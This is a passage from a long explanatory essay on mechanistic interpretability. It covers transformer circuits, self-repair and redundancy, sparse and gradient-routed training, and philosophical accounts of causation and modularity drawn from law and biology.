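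GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colors, but it is right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active in this task too, but they attend to the right color as well as the wrong ones. Forcing three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colors raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Pointing a negative mover at the wrong colors was almost certain to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting the inhibition heads provides better evidence. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled. The circuit for the name task predicts this response, so these heads seem to interact in the same way on very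 different prompts.

### Joining circuits for string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks that are related by design. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, including these six:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
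| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, they trained a mask that keeps some of the model's activations and replaces the rest with their averages. The masked model had to match the full model's output while keeping as few activations as possible. All ten resulting circuits matched the full model closely on their own operation, scoring at least 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations.

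Some of the circuits were related as one would expect. The copy circuit was the smallest and was mostly contained in the others, and the circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy strings. But the copy circuit could not repeat a string, although repeating is just copying twice. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift shared more activations with each other than most circuits did, but they did worse than most on other tasks.

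A circuit's score on another task can also be misleadingly high when the two tasks share some correct outputs. Copying and swapping both leave the middle of the string unchanged, so the copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task when Mondorf and colleagues counted every output token. It scored 0.01 when they counted only the tokens where the correct answers differ.

They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one:

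| Circuits joined | Tested on | Accuracy of each alone | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | Neither can do it | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | Lower | 33% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% and 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% and 96% | 45% |

The first result is the most striking because the joined circuit gained an ability that neither part had. In composition, one operation usually works on the output of another, but that would not produce an echo here. Repeating A B and then reversing it gives B A B A, as does reversing it first, whereas echoing gives A B B. There is no reason to expect an echo from what the two circuits do separately. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that joining them may move the activations towards a state that suits a different task. The full model can already echo strings with over 95% accuracy, so restoring some of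 the activations that echoing needs could bring the ability back, whichever circuits they came from.

The last row is harder to reconcile with composability. The joined circuit contains everything in the reverse circuit, but its accuracy on reversing strings is less than half as high. Either the added activations interfere, or the average values assigned to activations outside the joined circuit do, because they come from only one of the two tasks. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that gaining a new ability may weaken an old one.

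### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Researchers can combine circuits like subroutines in a program only if each task uses the same components every time and those components differ from the ones used for unrelated tasks. If the important components changed from one addition problem to the next, there would be no addition circuit to combine with others. Joining the circuits for addition and grammar would also add nothing if both used exactly the same components.

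Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested these two properties, which they call consistency and specificity. They tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each unit mattered and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of units in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts.

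Consistency is the share of a prompt's important units that belong to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared accuracy after different ablations:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

They also compared each circuit with random units of the same kind and number. They did all this for whole attention heads and MLP layers and again for single MLP neurons, using two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP:

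| Units | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap (percentage points) | Extra accuracy lost compared with random units (share of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 56% |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 11% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 50% |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers recurred from prompt to prompt, but ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks, but they covered only a small part of what mattered on any one prompt. Mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar results.

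The choice of units partly explains this. The smaller Gemma models have 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 24 units. With EAP-IG, an average of at least 20 of these were MLP layers, whatever the task. Circuits that each contain most of a model's MLP layers have to overlap, and deleting so many layers would damage almost any ability. Most units in the Llama and Qwen circuits were heads, but those circuits still included many MLP layers, and the gap was also small in those models. The experiment therefore does not refute the finding about GPT-2 medium, which concerned only attention heads.

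Overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't by itself show that the tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the tasks may instead share a component because every task needs it. Overlap also depends on the search method. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had 56% of their combined heads and MLP layers in common, while the circuits EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had only 23% in common.

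The mover heads are useful because they serve several tasks, so a reusable part should not be specific to a single task either. If circuits are composable, tasks should share more of their circuits when they have a step in common. The coarse circuits overlapped substantially even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, while the neuron circuits hardly overlapped except between the two sets of science questions.

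Although the neuron circuits had low consistency, they still shared some neurons across prompts. If the top 10% were chosen at random for each prompt, almost no neuron would appear on half of the lists. The neurons that did recur also mattered a great deal, as the last column of the table shows. The models therefore have small groups of recurring, task-specific neurons, but these groups leave out most of what the model uses on a given prompt.

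Indirect object identification is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A further experiment by Li and Subramani in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. It replaced neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's activations with a few active features at a time. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely.

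Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Low consistency may therefore partly reflect differences in the prompts' content. A model could apply the same procedure to "Mary" and "Frodo" and still use different neurons or features to represent the two names.

### Networks trained with few connections

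In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to separate by changing how models are trained. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily spread its output over many parts of the residual stream.

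They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer a probability of about 86% while mean-ablating everything else. The nodes were single neurons and single channels of the attention heads and residual stream, and the edges were the nonzero weights between them.

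These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Ablating them severely reduced performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. However, Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size mainly by counting its edges, so the training method accounts for some of the difference. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few.

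One of the circuits decides whether to close a Python list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". It works in three steps:

1. The embedding of "[" writes to three channels of the residual stream, which mark the token as an opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these channels into one value. The head attends equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of this value, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
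3. A head in layer 4 reads the depth. If the depth is low, nearly all of this head's attention goes to a "sink" that contributes nothing. If the depth is high enough, the head attends to the text instead and makes the model predict "]]".

If k of the n tokens so far are opening brackets, and each has the value v, then

depth signal = k × v / n

This formula suggests two ways to make the model predict the wrong closing brackets. Suppose v is 1 and the threshold is 0.15 (both numbers are invented). A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has a signal of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts "]]". If the same list is 20 tokens long, the signal falls to 0.1 and the model wrongly predicts "]". A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens also has a signal of 0.1, so the model correctly predicts "]". Adding a two-token comment that contains an unmatched opening bracket raises the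 signal to 2/12, or 0.17, and the model wrongly predicts "]]".

Gao and colleagues fooled the model in both ways. Making the list longer also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is a stronger test than Wang and colleagues' second mention of Mary, because it is less obvious that a longer list would make a model miss the nesting.

Even this circuit contained redundancy, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. Attention layer 3 writes nearly the same depth signal to the same channel as layer 2. The researchers deleted the layer 3 signal and strengthened the layer 2 signal to compensate. To check that the two signals were redundant, they replaced the layer 3 signal with one calculated from layer 2. This raised the model's loss on its training text less than a fifth as much as deleting the signal did. They simplified a later MLP layer in a similar way. The published diagram has seven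 nodes and four edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work.

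These models show that a transformer can contain small, discrete circuits and still predict code, but they do not show that ordinary dense models contain such circuits. A dense model that fails on long lists may also be averaging over brackets, or it may fail for another reason.

Gao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training "bridges", which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one trained to match it. They changed the channel that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another feature had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore appears to use corresponding information, but it may not have an equally small circuit for each feature, because a bridge can map one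 sparse channel to a pattern across many dense units.

### Choosing where a network learns

Another way to encourage separate parts is to control which part of a network learns from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the network's normal computation unchanged but multiply the training signal by a mask that depends on the data:

signal passed back = mask × ordinary gradient

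A mask value of 1 leaves learning unchanged, while a value of 0 stops that example from sending any training signal back through the masked unit. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A second network that received only the half for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same image for all the others.

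Routing also affected data that the researchers had not selected. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. That coordinate also came to represent related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that once the chosen part helps to predict related text, less error remains to train the same features elsewhere. If so, absorption makes backups less likely to form, though ordinary networks form them even when one component already does the job.

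The routed part is not necessarily independent of the rest. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. They measured the model's loss immediately afterwards. They measured it again after briefly training the model on ordinary text and then on two documents about hazardous biology, to see whether the lost ability would return:

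| Text | Increase in loss after deletion | Increase after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Cloud and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the lasting damage is mostly to performance on biology text. But the deletion at first harmed performance on ordinary text slightly more. Routing had put some of the model's knowledge of biology in a known set of neurons, but the rest of the network had also come to depend on those neurons and needed further training to work without them.

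## What redundancy does and does not show about separate parts

When a network works almost as well without a component, it is tempting to conclude that the component was never a real part of whatever produces the behavior. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Removing component X leaves the behavior almost unchanged.
2. So the behavior does not need X.
3. A component that the behavior does not need does no work in producing it.
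4. A component that does no work in producing the behavior is not a real part of the mechanism.
5. So X is not a real part of the mechanism.
6. The same goes for every other component of the proposed circuit, so the circuit is not real either.

Premise 3 is false. A twin-engine airliner can fly on either engine alone, yet each supplies half the thrust in normal flight. The engines are also discrete parts, since a mechanic can remove one, test it on the ground and bolt it to another aircraft. Redundancy shows only that neither engine is necessary by itself, not that the aircraft could fly without both.

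The argument also fails on a machine whose parts are fully known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. For 1,565 of the 3,510 transistors, the loss made no difference to any game. By this argument, 45% of the transistors would therefore not be real parts of the mechanism, although some of them may have been idle in these games.

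Lesions that affect behavior can also mislead. Another 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about 385 were necessary for only some of them. Jonas and Kording warn against calling any of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each is part of something general, such as a circuit that adds two numbers. The chip's functional parts are its registers and its arithmetic unit, which contain many transistors each and serve every game.

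Evidence against separate parts would have to show that the parts' functions change when one of them fails. Suppose that when an aircraft's left engine failed, the rudder began to pump fuel and the right engine began to steer, and that a different failure reassigned the jobs in another way. The word "engine" would then describe only what a piece of the aircraft was doing at the time. By contrast, when the pilot opens the right engine's throttle, the engine produces more thrust, but the rule that connects throttle to thrust stays the same.

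### Causes that a single removal misses

Premise 3 resembles the but-for test in law, under which A caused B only if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two well-known kinds of case in which the test fails.

One is overdetermination, where two causes act together and either would have been enough. Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match. Write L for the lightning, M for the match and F for the fire, each 1 if it happens and 0 if not:

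F = max(L, M), with L = M = 1

Suppose lightning and a match each start a fire that would burn down a forest on its own. The forest would still burn if either were removed, so by the but-for test, neither is a cause. Redundant attention heads form the same kind of OR gate. Single ablations miss them because the remaining head is enough to produce the output.

The other is preemption, where one cause acts and prevents a second from acting. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though her rock broke the bottle.

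Halpern repairs the test by holding some of the other variables at the values they actually had. On his definition, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set W of other variables, changing X while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, the model must include variables for who throws and whose rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.

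| Case | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Breaks |
| Suzy does not throw | No | Yes | Breaks |
| Suzy does not throw, and "Billy's rock hits" stays at "no" | No | No | Survives |
| Billy does not throw | Yes | No | Breaks |

Suzy's throw is a cause because of the third row. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle breaks without it no matter which variables are held at their actual values. In the forest fire example, the fire is prevented only by changing both the lightning (L) and the match (M), so the two together are the cause and each is "part of a cause".

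Philosophers still disagree about such verdicts. Earlier versions of the definition counted the lightning and the match each as a cause. They also each count as a cause if a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, an idea that Sander Beckers has developed and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarizes. Dyrkolbotn argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle that any such theory should satisfy. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one. However, on all these accounts, an unnecessary event can still have contributed to the outcome, which is enough to defeat premise 3.

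### Preemption and overdetermination in networks

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The name movers are like Suzy, whose rock breaks the bottle, and the backups are like Billy, whose rock would have broken it if hers had missed. Applying Halpern's repair to the counterfactual test here means ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. Gong and colleagues used this experiment to confirm that the backups compensate for the name movers. Measuring a direct effect is the same kind of test, but with every other component held fixed. If a head works through later components, this also blocks its effect through them, so a researcher would have to hold only the backups fixed.

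The repair can also count something as a cause when it isn't one. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin before the station, so the train arrives either way. But if the model has a variable for "the train is on the left track", a researcher could undo the flip while holding this variable at "no". The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of its arrival. To avoid this, Halpern excludes situations that are less normal than what really happened.

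Erasure raises the same problem. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. The head has no net effect on the logit. But if researchers ablate the head while holding the neuron's contribution at −1, the logit falls by 1, so the head counts as a cause of the logit's value. The neuron is then cancelling a contribution that has been removed, a state that ordinary text may never produce. Before treating the result as proof of a hidden contribution, researchers need to check whether the components they held fixed were adding to the answer or subtracting from it.

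Overdetermination is harder to detect than preemption because no known component tells researchers where to start. Mueller describes two neurons that each push a later component close to its maximum. For example, let the neurons' activations a₁ and a₂ be 0 or 1, and let the later component's activation be

B = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 8a₁ + 8a₂ − 4

| Active neurons | z | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 1.00 |
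| One | 4 | 0.98 |
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 |

Ablating either neuron alone lowers B by only 0.02, while ablating both lowers it by 0.98. Mueller recommends also testing components by switching them on when they are inactive. With both neurons off, switching on either one raises B by 0.96, which reveals that neuron's effect without a search through pairs.

Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. The attention scores that Edin and colleagues studied a year later may be an example, but the evidence came from estimates within single heads.

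Removing a component can also have little effect because its influence does not carry through to the output. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the boulder does not cause the hiker to survive.

A component can matter to the next step of a network's computation but hardly affect the final answer. In Pythia-70M, an earlier search for the circuit that continues numbered lists had found a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but no earlier features feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain of earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. An ablation test based only on the output would have dismissed these features, even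 though they help explain how the model recognizes a sequence.

### Near-decomposability

If redundancy is no objection to parts, researchers need another standard for deciding whether a system has them. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, proposed near-decomposability, which requires interactions within each part to be much stronger than interactions between parts. His example is a building whose well-insulated rooms contain cubicles separated by thin partitions. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, but heat passes slowly between rooms. One can therefore study a room on its own over short periods, while over longer periods the other rooms matter only through their average temperatures.

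Simon later described a nearly decomposable system as boxes within boxes, in a 2002 article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Decomposable System*. His definition depends on speed, but a transformer computes each prediction in a single pass without settling into an equilibrium, so the size of effects can be used instead. A circuit would then be nearly decomposable from the rest of the network if ablating one of its components mainly affected the circuit's other components, while components outside the circuit responded weakly or only to some overall total. The final normalization couples components in this permitted way, because it depends only on the length of the whole residual stream.

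Self-repair would violate the standard if much of the response came from outside the circuit, and from different sources depending on which component was removed. In the name-moving circuit, the violation may be small. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads restored 2.28 logits, of which the documented backups supplied 1.11. If the two negative name movers supplied 39% of the response, as they did in *Copy Suppression*, only about 0.28 logits came from heads outside the published circuit. But this estimate combines two separate experiments, and a small net response can be the sum of large changes that mostly cancel.

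The result for single neurons on ordinary text looks worse for the idea of separate parts. The neurons that compensated most in Rushing and Nanda's experiment changed from token to token, so a boundary that contained most of the compensation on one token would often miss it on the next.

Whether complex systems are generally nearly decomposable is disputed. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, cites the philosopher William Wimsatt, who objected in 1972 that the parts of complex systems typically interact so much that their functions overlap. Analyzing such a system as a hierarchy of separate parts would then be seriously misleading.

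### The modularity condition

Another standard concerns the rules that components follow instead of how strongly they interact. A component's rule is the general relationship between its inputs and its output. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, requires a mechanism to be modular, meaning that it is possible in principle to change one component's rule without changing the others. If changing one rule automatically changes others, Woodward takes this as a sign that the proposed division into parts is wrong.

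An invented network shows how self-repair bears on this. Heads a and b both receive a signal x, and the output is y. Here are two descriptions of the network:

Description 1: a = x, b = 0, y = a + b

Description 2: a = x, b = x − a, y = a + b

Description 1 says that b = 0, and description 2 says that b = x − a. Both fit the intact network, where a = x and so x − a is always 0. If a researcher ablates a, b rises to x and the output stays the same. Under description 1, ablating a has therefore changed the rule for b, so the description is not modular. Under description 2, b has followed the same rule throughout. Boone points out that algebraically equivalent sets of equations can still imply different things about interventions, so at most one set describes the system correctly.

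Boone uses this condition to answer Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology who argues that compensation after gene knockouts makes biological systems non-modular. He replies that modularity allows any change causally downstream of the intervention but does not allow an intervention to alter relationships to which it has no causal connection.

In a network with frozen weights, every head and MLP layer computes a fixed function of its input, and ablating one does not change the others' functions. The complete computation is therefore modular however much self-repair occurs. Self-repair can still show that a simplified circuit diagram is not modular, as in description 1, and adding the missing connection fixes the diagram. But repeatedly adding connections may eventually reproduce the whole network, which is modular but not sparse. Modularity is therefore informative only about descriptions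 much smaller than the network.

A stricter failure would occur if nobody could change one supposed part without changing another. For example, two features might share the same neurons, so that ablating those neurons removed both. Woodward would conclude that the features are the wrong units. Nancy Cartwright rejects the modularity condition. In *Modularity*, she denies that a cause can always vary without a change in the other laws of its system, and concludes that not all causal systems are "epistemically convenient". On her view, each feature could be a real cause even if no experiment could separate them.

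This dispute is also unresolved. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) admitted gaps in an argument that Cartwright had criticized, but set aside most of her objections about causation and manipulation. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward accepts that many biological systems may not suit mechanistic explanations. For networks, the disagreement matters most if researchers keep failing to find units that they can change one at a time. That failure would count against separate parts under Woodward's condition, but for Cartwright it might only show the limits of the experiments.

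### How biologists kept talking about parts

Biologists have had to interpret compensation for much longer. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) dates the first report of compensation after a gene knockout to 1969, in yeast. According to Boone, Mitchell estimates that up to 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect, while other estimates are 10–15%. Mitchell concludes that biology needs new concepts of causation and new methods of investigation.

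Boone answers that many of these effects exist but nobody has run the right test. Mice without the MC5-R gene seemed normal in a long series of tests. Then researchers made them swim for an unrelated experiment and noticed that they stayed wet longer than other mice, which led to the discovery of a gland defect. A German clinic re-examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice with standardized tests and found previously unknown effects in 95% of them. An attention head that seems to do nothing on sentences about Mary and John may likewise matter on other text.

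When one gene makes up for the loss of another, biologists can look for it by disabling two genes together, much as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes zebrafish embryos that developed normally without the gene bag3. Two other genes, rpl10 and bag2, had become much more active in these embryos. The researchers tested bag2 because it resembles bag3, and thought rpl10 an unlikely substitute because it does not. Reducing bag2's activity had no effect on normal fish but caused severe heart and muscle defects in fish without bag3. A gene that becomes more active after a loss does not necessarily compensate for it, and neither does an attention head whose contribution rises after an ablation.

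Biologists also distinguish redundancy, where the substitute is a copy, from degeneracy, where structurally different components perform the same function. Boone cites a 2001 paper by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally for this definition of degeneracy, which is the usual one. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives an example from Eve Marder's work, in which two simulated circuits of neurons have different ion channels and synapses but produce the same rhythm. Backup heads are closer to degeneracy than to redundancy, since they overlap with the name movers on one task but do not all behave like them.

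The distinction matters because Karl Lashley seems to have misinterpreted his experiments on rats. The rats kept their abilities after he destroyed tissue throughout the cortex, and he inferred that all neurons are equivalent. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, a page on the website How Emotions Are Made, instead attributes his results to degeneracy, which means that different neurons can produce the same ability without being interchangeable. Like the argument from redundancy, Lashley's inference goes further than the evidence.

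Biologists could keep describing genes, neurons and limbs as parts because they did not require every part to be necessary. Boone gives the example of spiders, which can lose two or three legs and still walk. They walk badly at first, because the remaining legs still move as if all eight were there, but recover once their movements have adjusted. The initial impairment shows what the missing legs contributed, and the recovery shows how the rest of the body compensates.

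### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

A network with frozen weights cannot adapt or regrow, so it has no equivalent of the spider's recovery. Boone describes experiments that separate an immediate response from a slow one in Purkinje cells, neurons that fire in bursts and depend on a flow of sodium. When Swensen and Bean blocked part of this flow with a drug, the bursts continued because the change in voltage immediately reduced an opposing flow of potassium. The bursts also continued in mice that had grown up without the gene for one type of sodium channel, but mainly because the cells had come to let in more calcium. Self-repair within one pass through a network can resemble only the immediate response, in which existing components react to new inputs.

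Much of the compensation after gene knockouts is slow. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that zebrafish compensate when a mutation disables the gene egfl7, but not when researchers only suppress it. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* describes mutants that developed working blood vessels and were resistant to suppression of the same gene, a sign that they had developed by another route. The closest equivalent in a network is further training after a deletion. Cloud and colleagues' language model recovered nearly all of its loss on ordinary text through such training, but only because the training changed its weights. Evidence that organisms reorganize themselves is therefore not evidence that a network with fixed weights does.

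Self-repair is immediate, so researchers cannot observe the damage before compensation begins. They can instead record every activation in the original run and hold chosen components at those values, with a precision that few biological experiments allow.

Boone's defense of modularity also relies on feedback loops, and a transformer has none within a single pass. Without feedback, a cause can seem to have no effect if two of its paths to the outcome cancel. In Boone's example, eating fish might lower the risk of dementia through omega-3 fats and raise it by the same amount through mercury. Philosophers usually consider exact cancellation vanishingly unlikely, but Boone suspects it may be common in systems that resist disturbance. Partial cancellation is common in transformers. Training seems to produce it, since the layers of OLMo 7B began to reverse one another only as training went on.

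## Real units, useful idealizations and classical structure

Redundancy does not settle whether circuits are real. A circuit diagram might mark divisions that a network really has, or it might be one useful description among several, or a simplification that everyone knows is inaccurate. Each of these views has serious defenders, and the experiments bear on them differently.

### Networks with joints

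In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". The phrase implies that the network has natural divisions, whether or not anyone has found them. Someone who holds this realist view takes a messy circuit as a sign that researchers have divided the network in the wrong place.

Sharkey and colleagues think neurons, heads and layers are the wrong units to divide a network into. A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span more than one layer. Using the wrong units could also make a network look more redundant than it is. If one feature is spread over two heads, ablating either head leaves part of the feature intact, and the remaining head may look like a spare copy.

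The best argument for realism starts from generalization. A network that answers correctly on inputs it has never seen cannot have stored every answer, so it must contain a more general procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the ideal account of this internal structure the model's "ur-explanation" and argue that there is only one. They judge an explanation's faithfulness by how closely its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Many of the rival circuits that pass behavioral tests, which check only outputs, could therefore still be wrong.

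However, nobody has found suitable units. The leading candidates are the features that sparse autoencoders and similar methods learn. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million such features, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Larger dictionaries of features reduce the error, but a dictionary with one feature per input, the extreme case, would explain nothing. The features also depend on the text used to find them. Features learned from chats include a good one for refusing harmful requests, which features learned from general text usually lack.

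A realist can blame the tools when a search fails to find discrete circuits, but if every failure is explained this way, no result can count against realism. Realism is testable only if it predicts that better units will make circuits smaller, cover more of the behavior and vary less between searches, all at the same time. Neurons have passed part of this test, because they gave much smaller circuits than the coordinates of MLP outputs did, but the important neurons mostly changed from prompt to prompt.

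Ordinary networks may have few separable parts, since training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the parts that produce them are separable. The sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained had small, separate circuits, but they required a very large amount of computation.

### No privileged decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. A neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism and is itself produced by another, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different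 decomposition from someone who wants to detect deception.

This pluralism affects how to interpret feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder divides a feature into several narrower ones. For example, one feature for fruit might become separate features for apples and pears. Williams and colleagues argue that both sets may be useful, and that asking which is correct, as a realist would, assumes there is a single correct answer.

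Pluralism works well for compatible descriptions but less well for rivals at the same level. A diagram of heads and a diagram of the channels inside those heads can both be true. But a circuit that counts names and one that finds the repeated name conflict on sentences that mention Mary twice, so at most one of them can describe how the model processes those sentences, whatever the researcher's purpose.

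A pluralist therefore needs a way to tell complementary descriptions from conflicting ones. One way is to compare their predictions about interventions, since descriptions conflict if they predict different results for the same change to the network. Usefulness alone is too weak a standard, because an intervention that steers a model successfully may work through a pathway that natural inputs never use, as in the models that Liu and Chen modified.

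### Leaving things out on purpose

Scientists often use models that they know to be false. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum is

T = 2π √(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores friction and assumes that the swings are tiny. For swings of 10 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.2% longer, even without friction. For swings of 90 degrees it is about 18% longer. The idealization is harmless for a grandfather clock because physicists know how the error grows, and they can add correction terms when it matters.

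Circuits might be idealizations of this kind. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes the goal of mechanistic interpretability as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. Leaving a weak head out of a diagram only omits a detail. An attribution graph goes further by treating attention as fixed, even though its users know that attention would respond to a change.

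Ayonrinde and Jaburi would object to the second kind. They require mechanistic explanations to refer to real entities, unlike "epistemic" explanations, which may use idealizations to make something easier to understand or predict. But they also hold that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, so they could accept a circuit that consists entirely of real heads but omits the less important ones.

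A description that fits a network imperfectly can also be preferable because it lets researchers identify the network's mistakes. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of different inputs, which it treats as the same. A more complicated algorithm that included this exception would fit the network exactly. But then the network would be following its algorithm even on that pair, and there would be no basis for calling its answer a mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the inputs, a researcher has to prefer the simpler, less accurate algorithm.

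However, the simpler description isn't always better. Gao and colleagues studied a bracket-matching circuit that could be described as measuring how deeply a list is nested. The more exact description, that the circuit averages over the brackets so far, predicted that the model would fail on long lists.

Whether an omission misleads depends on what the circuit is used for. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit leaves out the backup heads. This is a good idealization for explaining how the model normally picks a name, but it would mislead someone trying to stop the model from doing so, because the backup heads help the model keep picking names without the name movers.

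The comparison with the pendulum fails for corrections. Each correction term brings the pendulum formula closer to the true period, but adding the backups and negative name movers to the naive circuit brought no such improvement on the hardest completeness test. Without an estimate of how the error grows, we can excuse a circuit's failures by calling it an idealization, but we can't predict them. The straight lines in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* are the closest thing so far to such an estimate, and they hold only within a limited range.

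### Patterns that compress

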